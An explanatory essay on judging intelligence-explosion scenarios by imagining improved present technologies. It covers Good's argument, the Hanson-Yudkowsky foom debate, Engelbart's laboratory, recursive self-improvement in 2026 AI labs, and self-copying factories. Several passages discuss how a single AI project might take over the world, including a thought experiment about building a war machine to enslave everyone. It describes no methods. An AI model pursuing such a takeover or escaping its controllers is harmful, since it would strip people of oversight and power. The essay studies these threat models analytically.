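# Extrapolating present technologies to test scenarios of rapid technological change

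## What does it mean to test a scenario by extrapolating a present technology?

A singularity-style scenario is a forecast in which a feedback loop makes technological change far faster than anything on record. In the usual version, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which help even more with building the next ones, and the world changes within years or even months. Nobody has observed such a transition, so anyone judging the forecast must do so indirectly. One way is to take something that already exists, such as a toolmaking firm, a factory or a research laboratory, imagine it much improved, and ask whether runaway change would follow.

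The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before it was associated with AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann talking about ever faster progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge used the word for the arrival of superhuman intellect, and held that people living before it cannot foresee what comes after. Taken strictly, that claim would rule out testing scenarios by extrapolating present technologies.

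### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The core argument dates from the early 1960s. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a paragraph for it. It runs in four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself.
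4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He left the repetition in the fourth step implicit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells it out as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

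The third step is more plausible than it looks. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and by definition it is a better designer than they are, so it ought to be able to improve on their best design, which is itself. But the definition doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the one before, or how long it takes to build. The gains might shrink at every round, or a round might take a decade, in which case there would still be a chain of better machines but not an explosion.

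Recursive self-improvement is the modern term for the chain in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, again and again. Ord uses the term for cases where people still do almost everything as well as for full automation, and he includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. So someone who learned that recursive self-improvement had begun would know very little about where it leads. They would need at least two measurements, the generation time and the doubling time. The generation time is how long one cycle takes, for example from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If each cycle takes six months and quadruples a system's ability, the generation time is six months and the doubling time is three months.

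Good believed that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. That counts against his timing, though none of the four steps depends on a date.

### Three claims that travel together

The idea of an intelligence explosion combines at least three claims: that AI research speeds up, that one project pulls far ahead of everyone else, and that the physical economy grows explosively. People on both sides often speak of these as one event, but a person can accept some of the claims and reject the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) already treats intelligence, technology and industrial explosions under separate headings.

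The claim that AI will speed up AI research is the closest to Good's. The period in which change speeds up is commonly called takeoff, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains it by the share of AI development that AI itself does. If a programming assistant does 1 per cent of the work of creating a new AI, a better one might do 5 or 50 per cent. A system able to do anything people can do could do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies.

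How much this helps depends on what drives AI progress. One driver is compute, the computing power available for training AI systems, running them and experimenting on them. Another is algorithmic progress: better results from the same compute, through better methods. In one standard model, Ord explains, the amount of AI labour is a product,

$$L = C \times A,$$

where $C$ is the compute that goes into the research and $A$ is the efficiency with which the AI systems use it. Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce without a single new chip. What can spoil this is a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits the result however much the other inputs grow. Time itself can be one. By Ord's account an AI can redesign the software wrapped around a fixed model in seconds, while a better way of training the model takes months and a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips takes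 decades. He expects the quickest loops to run dry early, because each touches only a small part of what makes a system good at research.

A takeoff is local if a single project pulls far ahead of everyone else, and global if the whole economy speeds up together. "Foom" is slang for a very fast local takeoff. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this. Hanson thought past trends gave reason to watch for a transition to world growth two or three orders of magnitude faster, starting some time in the next century and lasting several years. He called locality "the real sticking point". If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating small, modular pieces of knowledge and skill, and many developers share the same basic designs, the whole sector may grow very quickly without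 any project pulling far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. He also thought that AI systems with different designs could hardly trade improvements, so the gains would stay with whoever made them. Speed mattered less to him than his opponents supposed. Hanson tended to describe the scenario as taking about a week, and Yudkowsky answered that his argument would also hold if the foom took two years.

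The kind of loop is relevant to this dispute. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. They expect an explosion that also includes chip technology and production to spread power across many countries and industries.

Explosive growth of the physical economy needs its own argument, and *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is about the lack of one. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI systems would get much better very quickly once they did all the research on AI. But it finds almost no work on how a multitude of very able AI systems would lead to, say, molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) a year or two later. People who expect this assume that skilled workers are the main thing in short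 supply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century's worth of progress could fit into a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers, even if AI systems never speed up their own improvement.

### The four parts of a thought experiment

This kind of thought experiment has four parts: the technology it starts from, the property the thinker changes, the things the thinker holds fixed, and the verdict on the scenario.

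Suppose a village baker takes four hours to turn flour into bread: twenty minutes to mix the dough, three hours for it to rise and forty minutes to bake it. The starting technology is the oven, and the property to change is its speed. If the oven bakes ten times as fast, in four minutes, and the yeast, the baker and everything else in the shop stay the same, the bread is ready in three hours and twenty-four minutes. The tenfold improvement saves 15 per cent of the time, and an infinitely fast oven would save only four minutes more. The conclusion is that a faster oven alone would not change bread-making much.

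If we change one assumption, so that there is always risen dough waiting for a place in the oven, then the oven was the bottleneck. The baker can now make up to ten times as many loaves a day, until the dough or the customers run out. The same improvement to the same oven leads to a very different conclusion. Neither bakery takes off, though, because there is no feedback loop in which faster baking helps someone build a better oven.

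The property being extrapolated needs to be specified more carefully than it usually is. "Much better AI" could mean AI that is faster, more numerous, cheaper, or more general (able to do a wider range of tasks), and these are not interchangeable. Yudkowsky pointed out, for example, that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do the work of a hundred researchers working for a hundred years, though the total number of working years is the same.

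The result of an extrapolation tends to depend on what the thinker holds fixed, which is also the easiest part to leave unstated. Hanson made this complaint about mathematical models of foom. A model that includes only two factors that plausibly speed each other up, and omits everything else, including diminishing returns, can produce growth that accelerates to infinity. In practice, he wrote, dozens of factors interact in such loops, and the total is usually ordinary exponential growth.

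Good's paper contains a small example. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then one costing twice as much would fairly probably be ultraintelligent. He started from a machine of ordinary human intellect, which did not exist, doubled the amount spent on it, and concluded that the step from ordinary to superhuman intellect is cheap. He assumed that extra money would buy a large gain in intellect, but he gave no reason for this, and doubling the money might just as well buy two machines of ordinary intellect.

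Epoch AI asks for the same explicitness but starts with the technology that someone hopes to reach. It recommends defining that technology concretely, stating the assumptions about the AI (how many workers, how fast they are, and what machinery they have), and then estimating the time or resources needed. It also wants people to vary the assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes, as it did for the bakery when the dough was ready in advance.

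### How this differs from continuing a curve

Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured curve into the future. It takes less imagination and can be impressively accurate when the curve holds. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to calculate how powerful computers would be in 2008. In a comment in December 2008, Yudkowsky judged that Moravec had "more or less nailed it".

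Moravec had also claimed that the supercomputers of 2008 would have the brainpower of a human being, and he had spent fewer pages defending that claim. Yudkowsky could not judge it, because he thought AI theory was so poor that there was no evidence against it. He suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed and that a mind of roughly human power might run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, but he admitted that he had no real numbers to support this guess.

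Moravec could forecast computing power by extending a curve, but to say what a machine with that much power could do, he needed a separate premise connecting calculation with thought. That premise was still untested in 2008. A thought experiment about an improved technology is an attempt to reason directly about this kind of connection, from the improvement to its effects.

A second reason to go beyond the curve is that simply extending it assumes the conditions behind it will stay the same, while a singularity-style scenario is a claim that one of them will change. Moore's law held while human engineers, whose brains stayed the same, did the research. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if the same curve continued once the improving computers were doing the research themselves.

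Extrapolating a present technology draws on what forecasters call the outside view and the inside view. The outside view is a forecast from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to which one compares the new case. The inside view is a forecast from the causes at work in the case itself. In Yudkowsky's example, one can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because he is human and it has killed other humans (the outside view), or because the poison will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles (the inside view). In extrapolating a present technology, people start with a case they know from experience, then reason about how the same causes would play out in conditions they have not experienced.

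### Two opposite uses

Some people use the method to make a singularity-style scenario credible. They start from something familiar, change a property by an amount the reader will accept, and show that the result is already strange. For example, they imagine AI companies with far more researchers than today's, or far faster ones.

Others extrapolate a present technology to discredit a scenario. They choose a technology that resembles the one in the scenario but that nobody expects to grow out of control. Hanson imagined a firm that improves its own tools until it can take over the world, then asked why the AI version of this story is reasonable if the toolmaking version is not. This is a parity argument. If two scenarios share the same relevant features, anyone who rejects one must also reject the other or name a difference between them.

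When supporters of a scenario extrapolate a present technology, they are most at risk of overlooking a bottleneck, such as the three hours dough takes to rise however fast the oven is. The main risk for critics is choosing a technology that lacks the feature the scenario depends on. For example, bread doesn't help build ovens, so a bakery would be a poor argument against foom, which depends on AI helping to build better AI.

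## Would a familiar technology, much improved, take over the world?

Toolmaking doesn't have the bakery's defect, since people use tools to make better tools. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began with an imaginary toolmaking company called UberTool. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Aid can run in a circle, as when a better lathe makes better cutting tools and those make a better lathe. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools can improve together very quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually die out soon, and by his count no more than three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy.

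UberTool's managers believe they have found tools that can start another storm. They plan to spend millions on it, perhaps sell a few minor patents, and keep the important improvements for their own toolmakers. They will stay secret until their costs are low enough to let them enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists reviewing this plan. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify an investment, but what would convince them that the chance was even that good?

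Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to rank with the great inventions on Hanson's list, such as animal brains, human brains and industry. He thought farming, also on the list, set too low a standard. He added that he would distrust an UberTool whose managers talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

### Engelbart's laboratory

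Hanson had a real candidate in Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at solving hard problems. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, he made his own researchers the first test subjects. Because they were problem solvers building tools for problem solvers, they used every improvement in their own work, which would make them more effective in the next round. Engelbart called this bootstrapping, and he hoped it would drive human capability up "an exponential curve".

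On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed about a thousand computer professionals a single system, built by his laboratory, that combined the mouse, text with clickable links, and video conferencing. The laboratory was also the second site on the ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet. It had about 30 staff by 1969 and, according to the Computer History Museum, 50 at its peak.

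Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson argued that if the UberTool plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for Engelbart. He understood before almost anyone else that computer tools could improve one another, he knew in detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without displacing much. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

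Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference. Most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones. The small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools, and a team of 30 or 50 cannot supply them by itself.

In *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, the historians Bardini and Friedewald (2002) give other reasons. Engelbart volunteered to run the ARPANET's information service, hoping that its users would adopt his system and become the next stage of the bootstrapping, but most of them wanted a library. Simpler email programs made his own mail system unnecessary. Several of his best people left for Xerox's new research centre in 1970 and 1971. In 1972 he put the remaining staff into compulsory discussion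 groups, where they complained about unclear goals and his leadership. He then offered to pay half the fee for anyone who took Erhard Seminars Training, a self-help course. Some researchers gave up research and moved to communes. The Pentagon's research agency stopped its funding in 1974, and the institute sold the project three years later.

So the laboratory is a weaker test than Hanson made it out to be. If the staff were quarrelling and the sponsors were losing patience, the project could have collapsed even if the tools were capable of compounding. People also disagree about how much the tools helped. The Doug Engelbart Institute attributes the laboratory's creative record largely to everyone there using the new tools, but the institute bears his name and is not a neutral source. Still, parts of this history fit Hanson's explanation quite well. The system had few outside users to find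 its faults, and Xerox hired away the people who understood it.

### The super-city and the theory of betterness

Hanson's next example was far larger than a laboratory. In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a 2010 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he began with the price of land around New York. The land alone, without the buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006, for an area equal to a square 52 miles on a side. All the real estate in the developed world came to $62 trillion in 2002. Land makes up about a third of the value of real estate, so Hanson put New York's share at over 30 per cent. (His own figures give a little less, since three times 5.5 is 16.5, or about 27 per cent of 62.)

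He argued that this land is valuable mainly because of how people have organised the place. People want to be there because they expect to deal with others there. Yet much of the organisation dates from the age of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well. Suppose some brilliant theorists discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design one around the most advanced technology available. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which raises the gain from the next improvement. The designers collect trillions, spend them on better theories and better cities, and finally build a war machine and enslave everyone else.

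People don't worry that a much improved city would take over the world. Hanson explained that this is because nobody believes in a theory of cities that someone could discover in a flash of insight. Cities work well because people have got many details right. Changes might be cheaper to make in a city built from scratch, but only if the builders already knew which changes were good. He thought the same about minds. They are huge structures whose parts depend on one another much as a city's citizens do, so they improve best gradually, and nobody knows enough to redesign one all at once.

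The land prices support this argument less than they seem to. New York's rose fivefold in four years without anyone redesigning the city, so they cannot be a good measure of how well people have organised it. Readers of Overcoming Bias raised a more serious objection. Building a new city takes millions of tons of material and a population willing to move, while an AI has to rearrange very little matter. One reader wrote that cities lack "cheap, strongly self-reinforcing replication".

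Hanson replied that a design for an AI is equally useless until someone runs it on hardware and many people bring it their problems. He also cited New Songdo, a planned city in South Korea, as proof that developers can raise the money for a new city and profit from it. He said they don't know how to make one dramatically better than other cities. His second reply seems right to me about cities, but the comparison with hardware is weak, because copying a program onto another computer is far easier than building another New York.

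In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson considered a general theory of "betterness" instead of a technology. In his scenario, someone discovers the beginnings of such a theory and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After several rounds, he founds a business, a political party or an army and ends up ruling the world. This sounds silly because "better" is mostly a word for whatever people want, and there is little reason to expect one powerful theory of it.

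Hanson claimed that people who fear an intelligence explosion use the word "intelligence" in nearly the same way. An intelligent person, company or nation has many useful mental abilities, and making it smarter in general means improving a wide range of them, which there is usually no quick way to do. He allowed one exception, for things that someone has artificially held back. If a drug has dulled a person's mind, for example, removing the drug restores many abilities at once. He also granted that a general theory of intelligence was possible, but wanted clearer signs that one exists before taking the fear especially seriously.

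A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that good tea and good cars have no mechanism in common, but the many kinds of intelligent behaviour might, in which case improving that mechanism would improve them all. Another thought no theory was necessary, because a programmer with software structured like a brain could add some neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep the changes that worked. A computer could run such trials in less than the tens of thousands of years that evolution needs.

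AI has developed more as this second reader imagined than as Hanson did. Developers train a model by letting an automatic procedure adjust it repeatedly, and when they use more data and computing power, the model tends to improve at translation, programming and mathematics together. They do this without a theory of intelligence. A system with too little computing power is therefore rather like Hanson's drugged person, and his exception covers more cases than he supposed. But adding enough computing power is expensive, and nobody can do it secretly in a basement.

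### The argument behind the examples

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later definition of the "local explosion" he was arguing against, in which a small team and its AI become, within days to months, better than the rest of the world combined at innovation or at stealing resources. The three examples support a single argument against this scenario.

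1. To take over the world, a small project must become better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined.
2. Complex things such as toolsets, cities and minds improve mainly through a very large number of small, specific changes.
3. No single project can find most of these changes by itself. They come from a large community, and what the community learns is available to the project's rivals too.
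4. So a project that improves its own tools will pull only modestly ahead, and this is why UberTool and the super-city sound absurd.
5. An AI project is in the same position.
6. So a local takeoff is about as unlikely as UberTool's success, unless someone can name a relevant difference.

Hanson mostly defended the claim that progress consists of small changes, but his argument depends more on the claim that no single project can find them. Someone could agree that AI needs thousands of small insights and still expect a local takeoff, as long as one project could produce them. A toolmaking firm can't, because insights come from people and nearly all people work somewhere else. An AI company might be able to if it could run the equivalent of a whole research community on its own computers. Neither the city nor the theory of betterness shows whether that is possible.

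A parity argument can also be used in reverse, since someone who finds the AI scenario convincing may decide that the familiar one was less absurd than it looked. One of Hanson's readers did this, and proposed the British Empire as a limited foom that came from a new way of organising people. Hanson replied that this amounted to his own view, that a few innovations are unusually large and most progress comes from small ones.

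Hanson's 2016 book gives fifteen reasons to doubt a local explosion, some of which support the claim about small changes. For example, he argues that high-level design had made only a modest difference to the performance of AI systems in 60 years of research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser considered Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a local explosion, but agreed with a reader who had checked Hanson's sources and found the evidence much less clear than his confident sentences suggested.

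### The missing feedback loop

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to be UberTool. He disagreed about the reason, which determines whether an AI project would fail too.

In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky argued that most thinking happens in brain processes that people cannot observe in themselves. Engelbart's software improved on the typewriter by letting a writer cut and paste, but it could not help the writer's brain come up with good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, the 20 per cent improvement he expected would be only 2 per cent. The same would apply to scientists and programmers, whose creative work, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "happens in the shower".

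Hanson had asked Yudkowsky whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky thought the question was how much of the gain went into producing the next one, not how large it was. He compared Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50 per cent faster but no better at finding improvements, so this works only once.

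He then worked through the numbers for a company. If a 50 per cent gain in productivity leads to a further gain of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent, the staff end up about 67 per cent more productive in total ($1.5 \times 1.1 \times 1.01 \approx 1.67$). That is a good result for a business, but not enough to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. The benefit is even smaller if the company gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 per cent more productive speeds up its total progress by half of 1 per cent.

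Engelbart's feedback loop never closed, because his tools didn't improve the human brains that had to design the next ones. They made people faster at some tasks, but they didn't turn an average user into another Engelbart. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the menu for shutting down Windows Vista. Forty-three people at Microsoft had some say in it over more than a year, and the result was a couple of hundred lines of unimpressive code. He argued that to foom, a project has to internalize as much as possible of what drives its progress. UberTool would have had to leave most of that outside, in the heads of engineers all over the world. If the tool were itself a mind, it might take over more and more of those engineers' work.

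This is closer to Hanson's explanation than either man's tone suggests, since both thought that a small team of toolmakers depends on a large outside community. Yudkowsky disagreed with step 5, the claim that an AI project must depend on such a community in the same way.

Yudkowsky made the wider case in "Recursive Self-Improvement". Natural selection built human brains over hundreds of millions of years. Those brains, which have hardly changed in the last ten thousand years, then produced science and technology at a roughly exponential rate, but nobody used the science to redesign the brains. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI uses the old method in its own thinking. It can install the new method and start on the next problem as a slightly different thinker. The past contains no loop of this kind, so Yudkowsky did not expect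 past trends to continue once one existed.

His simplest illustration was a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total return $y$ grows in a straight line with time $t$. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the growth at any moment depends on how much has already accumulated:

$$y = mt \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = my,$$

where $m$ sets the rate, and the solution is the exponential curve of compound interest. A $100 bond that pays 10 per cent earns $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it at the same rate. Yudkowsky did not think that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations. He used them to show how much a forecast can change when the output of a process becomes its input.

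Yudkowsky knew that a closed loop of self-improvement can still stall. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could modify some of its own rules for finding rules. It improved a little and then stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall like this or to take off, because steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

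Hanson answered that one kind of growth had opened up others before, and that whether AI was another such case depended on how one described it. Yudkowsky replied that no one can tell what the new loop will do from a description too coarse to include it. Hanson defended his preference for familiar cases in "Test Near, Apply Far", and Yudkowsky used the arrival of human brains as a counterexample in "Surprised by Brains".

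I think Yudkowsky successfully answered the parity argument by naming a relevant difference between AI and UberTool. But he gave much weaker grounds for thinking that closing the loop would produce a takeoff rather than another Eurisko.

### The two sides in 2026

Hanson listed the conditions that keep one competitor from dominating a new technology: quality depends on many small choices, information leaks, and there are several competitors, who share standards and need inputs from one another. Each condition can be compared with the AI industry in 2026.

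The condition about competitors holds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models of broadly similar ability, and Chinese developers release strong models that anyone can download. This is very different from UberTool, where one firm has a secret set of tools. The resemblance is closer inside the companies, which can use a new model for their own research before they sell it. The models on sale therefore don't show how large a lead anyone has.

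Knowledge also spreads between companies, though perhaps less freely than it once did. Researchers change employers, and competitors study one another's products. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and the whole industry adopted it. The design mattered a great deal, but it gave no single company control of the field. Its importance counts somewhat against Hanson, who had written a year earlier that high-level design matters little.

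Departing staff may leak less knowledge to competitors as AI systems do more of the research. When Engelbart's engineers went to Xerox, they took what they had learned. An AI system cannot resign and join a competitor. But a thief who copied its files would get everything it had learned at once, and no one could copy everything a laboratory's engineers know.

Whether progress in AI consists mostly of small insights is harder to judge. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy". His evidence was that the most cited papers in every field receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from the early nineteenth century on. He said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind. In the same conversation he put human-level AI at least a century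 away, which now looks badly wrong. That is a reason to trust his judgement of the field less, but it doesn't show that progress is lumpy, because many small steps taken quickly could also have made his forecast wrong.

Of Hanson's conditions, the one about inputs holds most clearly. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that Engelbart could write better software but still had to go to Intel for chips and to the power company for electricity. An AI company in 2026 depends on outside suppliers for both. Even if its AI could improve its own software, the company might still have to wait for other firms to build factories and power stations, and those firms can sell to its competitors.

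A feedback loop also runs through the whole industry. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the engineer J. Storrs Hall compared AI to aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France. Once people saw that the machines worked, money and talent poured in, the machines improved, and this attracted more money. Hall agreed with Hanson that a local foom was unlikely. His loop would speed up many companies together, and none of Hanson's three examples is an argument against that.

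Some features of AI have no counterpart in tools or cities. Unlike a lathe, which helps a toolmaker, an AI system can do part of the toolmaker's job. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its programming assistant, Claude Code. Writing code is only part of developing AI, and this figure doesn't measure how much research has sped up. Still, Claude does much of the work of making its successor, which Engelbart's software never did.

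An AI system is also far easier to multiply than a skilled worker. It takes decades to raise and train an engineer, but a company that has trained one capable AI system can run as many copies as its computers can handle and apply each improvement to all of them. This is a reason to doubt the claim that no project can supply thousands of small insights by itself. However, copies of one system may all miss the same things, and they can't replace the outside users who discover what is wrong with a product by trying to use it.

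In Yudkowsky's example, a company creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, so making its researchers 50 per cent more productive speeds up its total progress by only half of 1 per cent. If an AI company creates half of the progress it uses, the same gain speeds up the total by 25 per cent. An AI company that created only 1 per cent would be like UberTool, and Hanson would be right about it. The more of its progress an AI company can produce internally, the less we can infer about it from UberTool's failure.

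Even a company that produced all its own AI progress might not be able to dominate most industries. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common assumption that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every domain. Reed's argument is similar to the betterness argument but stronger, because Reed accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves. An AI system could become very good at designing its successors and still need practical experience to run a shipyard or a hospital.

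## What would far better factories do to economic growth?

Shipyards and hospitals need steel, concrete and machinery, so even a company with superb AI would depend on how fast the world can produce them. Hanson studied this part of the problem, taking the factory as his starting technology. The US National Science Foundation held a workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology in 2000. Hanson complained about the resulting report, which got him invited to the next workshop, as he told a mailing list in *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003).

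Some people used "nanotechnology" as a new name for chemistry and materials science. Others meant a machine that could assemble almost anything from atoms. Eric Drexler, who proposed such machines, was arguing with the chemist Richard Smalley about whether they were possible. Hanson thought economists should stay out of that dispute. *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* starts with the mildest assumption about future factories and adds one more at each step, so readers can see which assumption produces which effect.

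### Five improvements to a factory

Hanson starts with atomic precision, where manufacturers can put some atoms exactly where they want them. This would allow new products, such as cheaper computers, cheaper sensors and perhaps tiny medical implants. The effects on society would depend on the product, and the way people build and pay for factories would not have to change.

Next, general-purpose plants replace most specialised ones, much as general-purpose computers replaced most chips designed for a single job in signal processing. The specialised chips were faster and used less energy, but manufacturers could mass-produce computers cheaply, and programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. General plants would replace specialised ones only if the savings on design and retooling outweighed the extra time, energy and materials they used. Products would then vary more and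 change faster, and factory workers' skills would be less specialised. Plants might be general to different degrees, making most consumer goods or just most kinds of mattress.

If the plants are also small and almost fully automatic, they can stand in or near people's homes. This arrangement, which Hanson calls local production, removes most of the cost of factory labour and of transporting finished goods, but people still have to pay for energy, materials, waste disposal, marketing, regulation and design. Hobbyists could design products, as they write programs for home computers, and other people could steal the designs. A company that owned the technical standards for the plants would have power like that of Intel and Microsoft over personal computers.

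Over-capacity means the plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do. An extra hour of a plant's time then costs almost nothing. Most of the price of a chair would cover design, advertising and satisfying regulators, so the furniture business would resemble the software business.

In the last scenario, a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. This is the only scenario in which Hanson saw a possible large and sudden advantage for whichever company or military power got there first. Under the milder assumptions, an owner who wants more plants has to buy them from suppliers, who can also sell to competitors. The owner of a self-copying plant can use it to make more, so a head start gives that owner more plants than its rivals. A project that starts six months early has about twenty times as many plants as its rivals if copying takes six weeks, but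 only about 40 per cent more if copying takes a year.

Hanson added that the size of the advantage depends on the cost of production just before the breakthrough. If the world were already full of idle factories, the ability to make more would be worth little. The owner also needs product designs that make use of the lower costs.

### Local plants need not be self-copying plants

In *Whither Manufacturing?*, a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson saw no general reason to expect nanotechnology to bring a boom in local production, because the best place to make something depends on a trade-off between the advantages and disadvantages of large scale. People often picture advanced nanotechnology as a home appliance that makes anything its owner asks for. In a passage quoted in the Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)*, Hanson suggested that people had "learned too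 much from the PC case" and noted that computing itself was becoming less local. In 1996, a member of a mailing list claimed that molecular manufacturing would probably make almost anything cheaper to produce locally than to transport. Hanson (1996) told him to defend this, and pointed out that companies also have to invent products, retool for them and market them.

A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong thought the one clear advantage of local plants would be delivery within hours of an order, but expected only a plant or two in each small city, not one in every garage. The reader was more interested in a machine the size of a minivan that could make the parts for a copy of itself. With a couple of those, people could start turning the whole Moon into useful products.

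Runaway growth therefore depends little on whether production is local. A home workshop that makes toys but can't make more workshops will never multiply, while a country's industry could copy itself as a whole even if no single machine in it could.

### Free goods compared with self-copying plants

A simple way to estimate the value of cheaper manufacturing is to look at its share of spending. Suppose that 15 per cent of what people spend goes on manufacturing, and that manufacturing becomes free while everything else stays the same. What used to cost $100 now costs $85, and the same income buys

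$$\frac{100}{85} \approx 1.18$$

times as much, or about 18 per cent more. If consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year, people get an improvement of that size every eight years or so anyway. Free manufacturing would provide it only once, because the cost cannot fall below zero. Most of the gain also comes before manufacturing is free. If it becomes ten times cheaper, the same income already buys nearly 16 per cent more.

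In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson uses the parts of a tractor to illustrate the same limit that the baker's faster oven ran into. The economists Jones and Tonetti found a similar limit when they recalculated past growth as if people had stopped automating new tasks while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Productivity grew far more slowly in this recalculation, because the remaining tasks were "weak links" that held back the total.

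Self-copying factories break the assumption that everything else stays the same. If every factory copies itself every six weeks, one factory becomes 256 in 48 weeks and more than 100,000 in two years, without any further inventions.

The plants would eventually run short of something. If there is enough of some metal for 10,000 plants, it lasts about 80 weeks. If miners then find as much again, the supply lasts only six weeks longer. After that, the number of plants can grow no faster than the supply of metal.

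### The world's worst investment

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) concluded that a technology must be so widely useful to cause explosive growth that it greatly raises the return on the worst investment anyone in the world still chooses to make.

Possible investments can be ranked from most to least profitable. Investors fund them in that order until they reach a project that is barely worth the money, and that project sets the going rate of return. A technology that makes a few good projects much better has little effect on this rate. Competitors race to be first into the improved business, and the race uses up most of the extra profit. To speed up the whole economy, the technology has to improve the barely worthwhile projects, which are in every kind of business.

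In Hanson's model, the growth rate of the economy is the share of capital that goes into making more capital, multiplied by the return on it. His estimates for 1995 were 34 per cent and 10 per cent, which gives growth of 3.4 per cent a year. If people had reinvested everything, the economy would still have grown by only 10 per cent. Even an economy that reinvested everything would need a return of about 70 per cent, compounded continuously, to double every year.

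A technology can't raise returns that much by improving just one input. Hanson's list of inputs includes land, raw materials, energy, specialised workers, places to dump waste, access to distribution and advertising, courts, and approval from regulators. He thought that making electricity almost free to generate would have only a minor effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for transporting it. He also required that investments, on balance, benefit people other than the investors. No technology had yet met these conditions, though he thought all new technologies combined might meet them in about a century and a half.

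A machine that replaces workers is the obvious candidate, because nearly every project needs labour. Hanson took this view in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He wrote that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and people multiply slowly. If factories could make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy might double every month or so. This is consistent with his argument against UberTool, because such growth could speed up the whole economy without putting one firm in charge of it.

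Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automated production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automated research would raise growth further, but they doubt that it would be enough by itself.

### An economy that builds its own workers

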